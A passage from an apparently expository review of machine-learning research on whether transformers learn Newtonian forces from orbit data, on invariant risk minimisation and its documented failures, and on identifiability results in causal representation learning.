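With 6,400 tokens, the formula gives an $R^2$ of about 0.99 for 128 bins but only 0.78 for 1,024. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers didn't help.

The law does not extend to the original experiment. It predicts a nearly perfect map for 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, but the network reached only 0.86. Liu and colleagues found that improvement slows sharply with very large datasets, and that cutting the number of bins to 128 helped much more than enlarging the embeddings. But having few bins makes the positions coarse, so the researchers recommend either using an intermediate number of bins or giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers.

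Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, which seems too strong. A network that predicts positions so accurately must recover finer detail somewhere, and they accept that the map could exist in a form that a linear fit misses.

Rounding may be a more basic obstacle. Each bin is about 0.0143 AU wide. For a planet at the earth's distance from a star like the sun, gravity shifts the next weekly position about 0.0145 AU, or one bin, from where a straight line would put it. At ten times that distance, the shift is a hundredth of a bin. A network can't calculate a pull that small from two or three rounded positions, so it has to use a longer record, which also suits the ellipse method.

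### Errors that accumulate

Representing positions as ordinary numbers causes a different problem when forecasting many steps. The network has to treat its own predictions as past positions, so each small error affects the next prediction. Bins limit this effect by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

Liu and colleagues studied this on a simpler dataset. Each sequence had one planet and 100 positions, with eccentricities up to 0.8 and $GM$ fixed at 1. They gave the network 50 positions and had it generate the next 50. Without a remedy, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

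The remedy was to add random errors to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

$$\tilde r_j=\vec r_j+\sigma\vec\epsilon_j,\qquad L=\sum_i\big\lVert f_\theta(\tilde r_0,\dots,\tilde r_i)-\vec r_{i+1}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde r_j$ is a past position with its error added, $f_\theta$ is the network, each $\vec\epsilon_j$ is a random draw from a standard Gaussian, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the errors. Setting $\sigma = 0.1$ worked best. Smaller errors did not make the network robust to its own mistakes, and larger ones obscured the orbit. When $\sigma$ and the number of bins were each tuned, networks that used ordinary numbers beat those that used bins at every dataset size. Without the added errors, they could do worse than those that used bins on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

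### A window of two positions

Even with both changes, the network did not compute forces precisely. As a third change, Liu and colleagues shortened the attention window, which limits how far back the network can look, from 100 positions to two. They call this inductive bias temporal locality, the assumption that the next state depends only on the immediate past. Two positions are enough for short time steps because Newton's law is a second-order differential equation.

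They then used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal values. For each quantity, they report the best $R^2$ from any layer. The quantities describing the ellipse were its two half-diameters and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest point to the sun.

| Quantity recovered | Window of 2 | Window of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and direction of the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
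| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The probe leaves about a hundredth as much of the force's variation unexplained with the short window. At intermediate lengths, networks represent the ellipse better and the force worse as the window grows.

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it to predict. With $GM$ fixed, the force depends only on the current position, and the current position and velocity together determine the ellipse. Both networks therefore have access to both sets of quantities, which is probably why even the lower scores are near 0.9. Liu and colleagues did not alter the force values inside a network to see whether its predictions changed. Still, the scores reverse so clearly with the length of the window that the length must affect what the network computes.

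The window of 100 also gave more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than computing a force from nearby points. If each coordinate has an error of 0.1, a velocity calculated from two positions 0.2 time units apart has an error of about 0.7 in each direction, while a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at speed 1. Fitting a curve to many positions can average out such errors.

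### The knowledge behind the short window

Liu and colleagues describe locality as a minimal assumption, and it is weaker than the priors in some earlier work. Vafa and colleagues mention a graph network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. Locality, by contrast, only limits the transformer to two positions and includes no information about masses or inverse squares.

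However, Liu and colleagues chose that limit because they knew the law was second-order. The training data would not have led them to it, because a longer window forecasts more accurately. Someone without their knowledge could look for the shortest window that still predicts acceptably, but they would have to assume that real mechanisms are local and decide how much accuracy to give up.

Two positions are also enough only because every star in their data had the same mass. In the earlier example, a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 time units. Its next horizontal coordinate is about 1.00 if $GM$ is 0.5, and about 0.82 if $GM$ is 5. The first two positions are the same in both cases, so a network would need at least a third to estimate the star's mass. The six-month intervals in the original data are an even bigger problem. A planet 0.3 AU from a star like the sun completes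 about three orbits in that time, so the force at its current position is by itself of little use for predicting its next position. Liu and colleagues list using a single time step as a limitation but do not discuss the fixed mass.

The short window is an architectural prior, but the added noise is a training choice that works like data augmentation. The noise prepares the network for its own errors but does not favour computing a force over fitting an ellipse. The success of the full method therefore cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

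Liu and colleagues speculate that a network computing forces could predict motion far outside its training data, but they did not test this. Their Newtonian network might make better predictions if a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, because after two more positions its window would contain nothing from before the collision. It would have no such advantage if the star lost mass, because its weights reflect a single value of $GM$.

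### What fine-tuning did to the original network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question whether Vafa and colleagues' transformer had failed to learn the force. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, they repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the information it was meant to reveal. They left a trained transformer's weights unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to predict the force. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear readout of the raw inputs reached 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's processing of those inputs. After full fine-tuning, the correlation averaged 0.05 and varied widely.

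They traced the damage to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning had weakened the representation of speed and distance but not of mass. They blame narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the mass of the sun. That criticism fits the test on our own solar system but fits the false force laws less well, since Vafa and colleagues say those came from simulated stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

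The frozen network had not captured Newton's law exactly either. The readout's average error was about 25 per cent, and symbolic regression gave a $1/r^2$ term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. The true law multiplies $1/r^2$ by the masses. The high correlations also do not contradict the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that a readout cannot show which quantities a network uses when many can be read from it.

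Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary training produced a fairly good representation of force, which full fine-tuning did not make use of. Keeping the network fixed and fitting a small readout may therefore give useful predictions under a shift even when retraining every weight on a few similar cases does not.

### Other training signals and more varied tasks

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the long window but changed the training task. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five runs, the average squared error of long forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU, and every run improved. The angular momentum labels required masses and velocities, so the network received extra information in training as well as a different loss. When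 it was given masses and velocities as inputs, predicting angular momentum helped in only three of five runs. Constant angular momentum is also a form of Kepler's equal-area rule, so the better forecasts do not show that the network computed a force.

Another version was first trained without physical labels, using coordinates relative to the star, to predict how its internal representation of a planet changes as the planet moves. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the directions of the predicted and true forces, scoring 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a right angle. It averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.27. These results come from a single training run, and a score of 0.54 corresponds to a predicted force 57 degrees away from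 the true one, but they suggest that a short window isn't the only way to make forces easier to learn.

Training on more varied tasks might also help, although the evidence comes from maps rather than orbits. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, without ever giving the coordinates. Networks trained on two or three types of question arranged the cities internally in much more similar ways than networks trained on one type, even when they shared no question type.

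Park then took a network that had learned a good map from training on all seven types of question, and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Fine-tuning on angles between cities let the network answer other types of question about the new cities, but fine-tuning on distances did not, and including such tasks in a mixture could make the results worse.

An extra task can favour computing the force over fitting an ellipse only if the two methods give different answers on it. They give the same answers on undisturbed orbits, so predicting more of these would not help, however many stars and planets they included. The answers differ when a star loses mass or a passing body deflects a planet, but none of the four orbit studies trained a network on such sequences.

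## Learning what stays constant from labelled environments

Data from undisturbed orbits cannot show which relations would survive a change, because nothing in those orbits changes. Data from several environments can show this, as long as someone recorded which environment each sample came from. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that training data usually come from several users, continents or years. The environment labels may therefore already exist in the records.

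In the virus example, suppose now that the second hospital treats the same kind of patients as the first but has a worse instrument, so the noise in $X_2$ has variance 4 instead of 1. The table gives the least-squares weights for each hospital and the mean squared errors.

| Inputs | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 (error 4) | 1 (error 4) |
| $X_2$ | 0.89 (error 0.89) | 0.67 (error 2.67) |
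| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.2 and 0.8 (error 0.8) | 0.5 and 0.5 (error 2) |

As before, only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight in both hospitals. ERM on the pooled patients gives weights of about 0.38 and 0.62.

Another common proposal is to minimise the error in the environment where it is highest. Here that means fitting the second hospital, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the predictor still depends on the instrument. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this robust training amounts to ERM with the environments weighted differently. It can prepare a predictor for conditions between those in the training data, but not for conditions beyond them.

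### Invariant causal prediction

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed invariant causal prediction, a procedure for finding the causes of a target variable by comparing environments. For every subset of the inputs, the analyst fits a regression and tests whether its weights and the distribution of its errors are the same in all environments. The analyst then keeps only the inputs that appear in every passing subset. If no environment changes the target's mechanism and the tests make no errors, the full set of the target's causes passes, so every input kept must be a cause.

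With the two hospitals, $X_1$ alone passes, and both subsets that include $X_2$ fail. But the empty subset also passes, because severity has the same distribution in both hospitals. No input belongs to the empty subset, so the procedure returns no causes. A third hospital where exposure varies more would solve this. If $N_1$ had variance 9 there, the variance of $Y$ would be 13 instead of 8, the empty subset would fail, and only $X_1$ would remain.

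The procedure therefore tends to identify too few causes, as Arjovsky and colleagues observed in simulations. They also list several reasons why the procedure doesn't suit neural networks. The number of subsets doubles with each input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. The inputs must be meaningful variables, which pixels are not. The test requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment. In a hospital where severity was harder to predict, $X_1$ would fail the test even though its weight was still 1.

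### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to remove these restrictions. Instead of selecting inputs, IRM trains a network to compute a representation $\Phi(x)$ of each input, such that one final predictor $w$ on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

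$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

This is a two-level problem. To check whether a representation is allowed, one has to solve a separate minimisation in each environment, and the representation changes at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simplified version. They fix $w$ at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and add a penalty if multiplying all the predictions by a slightly different number would reduce the loss in some environment:

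$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

When $\lambda=0$, this is ERM. A large $\lambda$ gives priority to invariance.

For a linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ in the two hospitals, the penalty is zero when the mean square of the prediction equals its covariance with $Y$. This gives one equation per hospital:

$$4a^2+8ab+9b^2=4a+8b,\qquad 4a^2+8ab+12b^2=4a+8b$$

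Subtracting the first from the second leaves $3b^2=0$, so the instrument must have no weight. Then $a$ is either 0 or 1, and $a=1$ has the lower error. This solution is the causal predictor, found using the labels without anyone stating which input is the cause. However, its total error over the two hospitals is 8, compared with about 3.1 for the pooled predictor, so $\lambda$ must be large enough to outweigh the difference.

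Arjovsky and colleagues tested a larger version of this model with ten causes and ten effects. In some set-ups they added hidden common causes or mixed the inputs so that no single input was a cause. They report that IRM, with 1,000 samples from each of three environments, estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups.

### Coloured digits

In their best-known experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They reversed a random 25 per cent of the labels, so a network that relies on the digit's shape can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. They then paired each label with a colour, red or green, and coloured the images. The colour disagreed with the image's (possibly reversed) label in 20 per cent of images in one training environment, 10 per cent in the other, and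 90 per cent in the test environment.

Predicting the label from colour alone is 85 per cent accurate on the pooled training data and 10 per cent accurate in the test environment. The label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape during training. Without the noise, a network could reach perfect training accuracy from shape.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
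|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM recovers most of what a designer would gain by removing the colour, without anyone telling the network that colour is the problem. But the comparison favours IRM because, as Kamath and colleagues report, Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily, while for IRM they tried random settings and selected the best network using a measure that included accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. However, when they used only the training environments to choose among the IRM networks, the chosen network did notably worse than always giving the neutral answer of zero.

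### Environments that differ in the right way

Labels help only if the environments differ in ways that matter. Suppose the second hospital has the same instrument as the first, and only exposure varies more there. The regression on both inputs then has weights 0.2 and 0.8 in both hospitals. This predictor is invariant across the training environments and has the lowest error, so IRM and ERM both return it. Its error still rises to 12.32 when the instrument breaks.

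Dividing one dataset into labelled environments doesn't create the missing variation. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which relations would hold elsewhere. Splitting the data by some other variable can make the halves differ but may destroy the relation that IRM is meant to find. For example, sorting the patients into mild and severe cases would change the relation between exposure and severity within each group.

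The unseen environments must also vary in the same way as the training environments. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments by a parameter, such as the share of digits with a misleading colour. If the data distribution is an analytic function of this parameter, meaning its behaviour over any small range determines it everywhere, then almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. This result holds for the original two-level objective and for finitely many inputs and labels. If the distribution is merely continuous, even training on every environment in the first quarter of the range can be insufficient, because the relation may change direction beyond it. We can't tell from the training data which case applies.

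### How many environments linear models need

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if their number exceeds

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent directions in the inputs that it keeps. The environments must also be in "linear general position", a condition that rules out redundant environments and fails only in exceptional cases. With 100 inputs, a representation of rank 50 needs more than 52 environments, and one of rank 10 needs more than 100. The formula can overstate the number of environments needed, since it gives more than three for the virus example, where two were enough.

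Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derive an exact threshold for how many training environments IRM needs in a classification model. Each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. The network receives a linear mixture of both. With more than $d_e$ training environments, IRM finds the best predictor based on the invariant features, apart from exceptional cases. With $d_e$ or fewer, as long as the environments' averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it instead. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited samples from each environment, so more data from the same environments would not help.

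A small example shows why. Suppose that an image's background has two features, greenness and brightness, each with variance 1. For cows, greenness averages 2 and brightness averages 1 in one country, and these averages are swapped in another. For camels, the averages have the opposite sign. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. The sum therefore passes the test for invariance, and it classifies 98 per cent of the animals correctly. If the animal's shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, also with variance 1, it classifies only 84 per cent correctly. In a third country, where greenness and brightness average −2 and −1 for cows, the sum classifies less than 2 per cent correctly.

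Adding the third country to the training data would rule out the sum. In general, each new environment imposes one more condition on such combinations, and $d_e+1$ conditions are enough to rule them all out. Nobody knows how many environmental features a collection of photographs has, but the number is probably far larger than the handful of environments in most image datasets.

### A network that is invariant only near its training data

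Nonlinear networks can fail even with more environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only the invariant features when an input's environmental features are close to one of the training environments, and otherwise uses all the features, as ERM would. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data are this close. With 1,000 environmental features, one version of the construction departs from invariant prediction on at most one training example in about 37 trillion, so the penalty is almost zero. But almost all the data from a moderately different environment are farther away, so the network behaves there like one trained by ERM. If the environmental relations are reversed, nearly all its answers can be wrong.

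This existence proof shows that IRM's penalty cannot exclude such a network, but whether training would produce one depends on the network's inductive biases. Kamath and colleagues also observe that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the network can in effect memorise them.

### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues found a simpler failure that does not depend on high dimensions or a lack of environments. They reduced the coloured-digits task to two clues, one for shape and one for colour. Each clue equals 1 or −1 and disagrees with the label $Y$ at a certain rate. With the original rates, the simplified version of IRM works as intended. It fails when shape disagrees with the label in 10 per cent of cases everywhere, while colour disagrees in 20 per cent in one training environment, 25 per cent in the other and 90 per cent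 in the test environment. The table shows the resulting predictor's output next to the true average of $Y$ in each environment.

| Shape, colour | Predictor's output | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The predictor isn't invariant, since an output of 0.29 corresponds to a different average in each environment. But the penalty only measures whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the loss. The outputs are too high when the clues agree and too low when they disagree, and these errors cancel exactly in both training environments, so the penalty is zero.

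In the test environment, this predictor has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for a predictor that uses only shape. Raising $\lambda$ makes it depend more on colour. Adding any number of training environments where colour disagrees in less than 28 per cent of cases would give the same result. The problem disappears when the average rate of disagreement over the training environments is between 29 and 71 per cent, which requires some environments where colour is of little use or misleading.

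The original two-level objective does not have this flaw, but it is also hard to apply to real samples. In one example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues shifted the rates of disagreement by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. Even the simplified constraint, enforced exactly, then permitted only the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty tolerates such errors, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

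When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the unfavourable rates, IRM and ERM performed about equally. IRM's disadvantage relative to ERM was clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, as in the two-clue model.

### The DomainBed comparison

Despite these problems, IRM and its relatives could still do well in practice, and early papers often reported gains over ERM. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the IRM paper, suspected that weak baselines and inconsistent tuning explained many of these gains. They built a test suite called DomainBed. Its first version had seven image datasets, including coloured digits and PACS, whose four environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods, each time holding out one environment for testing.

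ERM with a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning beat the best published results on all four datasets for which earlier records were listed. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.5. When every method had the same advantages, none beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing each method's settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty. The table shows average accuracy (%) in held-out environments.

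| Data used to choose settings | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back samples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Each training environment in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Samples from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

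IRM's large advantage on coloured digits appears only in the last row, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid comparison because it uses data a developer would not have. In the first row, settings are chosen by the score on samples from the training environments. When the environment with reversed colours is held out, a network that relies on colour scores about 85 per cent on these samples, and one that relies on shape scores at most 75. A developer who chooses settings this way will discard the invariant network even if IRM has found it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

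Accuracy also varies widely around the 52 per cent average, depending on which environment is held out. If the environment with reversed colours is one of the two used for training, the colour correlations roughly cancel, and even ERM should learn to use shape. An ideal ERM network would score 75 per cent when either of the other environments is held out and 10 per cent when the reversed one is, an average of about 53. The networks' average was close to this, so they fail mainly when training does not include the reversed environment.

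### What the benchmarks test

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that coloured digits is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changes the relation between images and labels. In the others, the images look different but probably keep the same correct labels, as when a photo of a dog and a drawing of one are both labelled "dog". These datasets therefore mostly test covariate shift, whereas IRM is intended for cases where a useful relation weakens or reverses.

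Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated that the usefulness of invariance would depend on where the labels come from. When people label images by looking at them, the image in a sense causes the label, so their relation is usually stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They expect invariance to be more useful when the label comes from another source, such as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

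A mild change in the relation isn't enough to distinguish the methods either. In the virus example, the predictor trained on patients pooled from both hospitals has an error of 1.7 in a new hospital where the instrument's noise has variance 3, and 2.9 where the variance is 6. The causal predictor has an error of 4 in both. It does as well as the pooled predictor only when the variance reaches 9, more than twice the level in the worse training hospital. If a benchmark's held-out environments stay below that level, ERM will have the lower error in every comparison.

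The argument explains why ERM does well on these datasets, but neither it nor Nastl and Hardt's results on tabular tasks are evidence that invariance methods do well on others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more realistic tests. They also question the purpose of some existing tests, since a developer who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

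### Methods that do better than ERM

Some methods have since beaten ERM on the DomainBed datasets, but the largest gains have come from averaging networks rather than searching for invariance. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) compare methods on the five datasets other than the two digit datasets. SWAD averages a network's weights from many points during training. SRA, their own method, groups inputs that receive similar predictions and makes the representations within each group similar across environments.

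| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| IRM | 61.6 |
| ERM | 63.3 |
| SRA | 64.6 |
| SWAD with IRM | 65.4 |
| SWAD | 66.9 |
| SWAD with SRA | 67.9 |
| SWAD with SRA, several networks averaged | 68.6 |

Adding IRM to SWAD lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points. Almost all of the drop comes from one large dataset, DomainNet, where accuracy falls from 46.5 to 39.9 per cent, while the other four change by 0.4 points or less. The original DomainBed results show the same pattern, as the averages of ERM and IRM differ by only about 0.2 points without DomainNet.

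Vuong and colleagues attribute the failures to methods that pursue a sufficient condition for generalisation at the expense of a necessary one. The necessary condition is that a representation keeps all the information in the invariant features, since otherwise no predictor built on it can work in every environment. Discarding everything else would be sufficient if the training environments covered all the values the invariant features can take, but a few environments are not enough to verify that a method has discarded only the right things. Many methods that pursue the sufficient condition also lose useful information. For example, forcing representations to have the same distribution in every environment must increase the error when label frequencies differ between environments. Another method adds to IRM a penalty on how much information the representation keeps. Raising the penalty's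 strength from 1 to 100 reduced the method's accuracy on PACS from 88.1 to 75.8 per cent, and on the sketches from 82.6 to 44.1 per cent.

On this account, averaging helps because different networks pick up different features, so together they are less likely to miss the invariant ones. Vuong and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proof, and the explanation does not fit IRM well. They accept that IRM's aim violates neither of their necessary conditions, and attribute its poor results to the small number of environments. The results of their own method support the theory only partly, since it beats ERM by at least 3.4 points on two datasets but does worse than some competing method on two others.

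Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, drop the requirement that the test environment remain unseen and also use its unlabelled inputs. They estimate the relation between inputs and labels separately in each training environment, then train a classifier for the worst mixture of these relations on inputs close to the ones observed. They report substantial gains over existing methods on coloured digits and two sets of photographs with spurious features, particularly when test inputs are scarce. ERM does not use test inputs, so these results don't show which method is better with environment labels alone. The approach also assumes that the relation in the test environment is close to some mixture of the estimated ones. This assumption fails if colour misleads in 10 and 20 per cent of cases in the training environments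 but 90 per cent in the test environment, because mixing the training environments only produces rates between 10 and 20 per cent.

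## Learning hidden causes from interventions and paired observations

Invariance methods use environment labels to find a relation that holds under new conditions. Causal representation learning is more ambitious. Schölkopf and colleagues describe its aim as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations such as pixels. If each coordinate of a network's representation matched one such variable, a change of lighting would alter only one coordinate, and predictors that use the other coordinates would keep working.

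In the usual set-up, hidden variables $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ follow a structural causal model, and a mixing function $g$ turns them into the observation $x=g(z)$. The learner receives only $x$. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) divides the task into inverting the mixing function and finding which of the recovered variables cause which others.

Exact recovery is too much to ask, since no image reveals whether size comes before brightness in the list, or in what units to measure them. The usual goal is therefore recovery up to relabelling and rescaling:

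$$\hat z = PDz+c$$

$P$ changes the order of the variables, $D$ multiplies each by a non-zero constant, and $c$ shifts them. If an object has size 2 and brightness 5, a network may output (50, −2). A later predictor can adjust to any order and units, but someone who wants to act on the representation still has to work out which variable each coordinate represents. Weaker results recover each variable only up to an invertible function, or recover a group of variables without separating its members. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) considers recovering groups, or blocks, often more realistic.

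Unlabelled images can't separate the variables at all, so every theorem below adds some information.

### A label that changes the distribution

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent signals from a mixture. Nonlinear ICA, which allows $g$ to be any smooth invertible function, becomes possible when each observation comes with an auxiliary label $u$, such as a class or time period, that affects the distribution of the hidden variables.

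Suppose that, for each value of $u$, the hidden variables are independent Gaussians whose means and variances depend on $u$. The learner can compare how common an image is under label $u$ and under a reference label $u_0$. The mixing function stretches space in the same way under both, so its contribution cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid u)}{p(x\mid u_0)}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[a_i(u)\,z_i+b_i(u)\,z_i^2\big]+c(u)$$

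The coefficients depend only on the means and variances. There are $2d$ hidden terms, the $z_i$ and their squares, so $2d$ labels besides the reference determine these terms up to a linear transformation, if the labels differ enough. Any alternative set of variables that fits the data equally well must satisfy similar equations, so each true variable and its square are weighted sums of the alternative variables and their squares. If $z_i$ combined two alternative variables, $z_i^2$ would contain their product, and if $z_i$ contained a square, $z_i^2$ would contain a fourth power. Neither is among the allowed terms, so $z_i$ must be a single alternative variable, rescaled and shifted. For two hidden variables, such as an object's size and brightness, this takes five labels, including the reference.

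*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for hidden variables that influence one another. The proof assumes a smooth, invertible mixing function and linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise. For each variable that responds to the label, some value of $u$ must also remove the influence of its causes, so the labels have to include something close to an intervention. The theorem then identifies the responsive variables up to relabelling and rescaling, but the remaining ones only as a block.

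### What two observations share

A network can also learn from paired observations, such as two photographs of the same object that differ only in lighting. If it must produce the same output for both, it can't encode the lighting. If training also rewards it for keeping as much information as possible, it has to encode everything else.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) restates a theorem for this approach, which covers any two "views" of one event, such as an image and a sensor reading. The hidden variables may have almost any smooth distribution, but each view must be a smooth, invertible function of the variables that affect it. Under these conditions, the variables common to both views can be recovered as a block, up to an invertible function. Using several kinds of pairs can narrow the block down. For example,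 in scenes that vary in size, brightness and position, pairs that differ only in brightness share size and position, while pairs that differ only in position share size and brightness, so size is the only variable in both blocks.

This theorem assumes little about the causal model, but it requires the shared variables to have exactly the same values in both paired views. Two sensors that record the same event can meet this condition, but two hospitals that treat different patients can't.

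When someone can name the hidden variables, another option is to label them directly. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that imprecise labels for 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the images were enough to train and select disentangled representations on seven datasets.

### How an intervention excludes the rotated solution

In the earlier example, a learner could not use images alone to distinguish size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, each with variance 1, from the rotated pair $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. The sum $z_1+z_2$ together with brightness $z_2$ also fits the images, and a learner that settled on this pair might conclude that brightness is a cause of the sum.

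An experimenter collects two more sets of images. In one, new lamps reduce the variance of brightness to 0.25. In the other, the experimenter draws new sizes with variance 0.25. The learner knows that each set comes from an intervention on a single hidden variable, but not which variable.

| Candidate variables | New brightness | New sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Size and brightness | Variance of brightness falls to 0.25 | Variance of size falls to 0.25 |
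| Rotated pair | Both variances fall to 0.625, with correlation 0.6 | Both variances fall to 0.625, with correlation −0.6 |
| Sum and brightness | Variance of brightness falls to 0.25; the sum is still brightness plus noise of variance 1 | The sum is still brightness plus noise, now of variance 0.25 |

The first intervention alone excludes the rotated pair. The pair's two variables were independent, so an intervention on one should have left the other's variance at 1. The same argument excludes every other angle except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the variables or change their signs.

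The sum and brightness remain a possible pair of hidden causes after the first intervention, because only the distribution of brightness has changed. The second intervention rules them out if the learner knows that it was hard, because a hard intervention would have removed the sum's dependence on brightness. A soft intervention could have changed the noise and kept that dependence, so a learner that has to allow for soft interventions can't reject this pair.

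*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that two hidden variables and their causal graph can be recovered, up to the variables' order and an invertible function of each. The theorem requires data collected without interventions, data from one hard intervention on each variable, and some regularity conditions. The intervention targets can be unknown, and the theorem doesn't assume a particular formula for the mechanisms or the mixing function. The paper also shows that interventions alone can't identify the variables more precisely.

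### Exchanging assumptions for experiments

The number of interventions required depends on how much the learner assumes about the mixing function. Suppose an experimenter fixes brightness at 0. In the resulting images, a coordinate that represents brightness must be constant. If the learner considers only linear combinations of size and brightness, this forces the weight on size to be zero, and one experiment is enough. If it considers any smooth invertible representation, the coordinate

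$$z_2\,(1+z_1^2)$$

also passes, since it is 0 whenever brightness is 0. A second experiment with brightness fixed at 1 would exclude it, but not some other function that is constant at both values. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) shows that, with few restrictions on the mixing function, several such interventions on a variable recover it approximately, up to an invertible function.

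Other theorems use different combinations of assumptions. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* requires a linear mixing function and hard interventions that together cover every hidden variable. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) allows soft interventions but still requires one on every hidden variable. The paper lists this as a limitation because it is strange to assume experiments on variables that nobody has yet identified, and some may be impossible to intervene on. It adds that real interventions may affect more than one variable. When they do, and the targets are unknown, one result in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) recovers each variable only in a mixture with its direct and indirect causes, much like the sum of size and brightness.

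Extra information thus reduces the assumptions a learner needs, but all of these theorems still require some. Recovering the hidden variables may also not be enough to give a usable causal model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which a learner identifies two hidden variables up to order and scale, but the causal model over them is not valid for the interventions in question.

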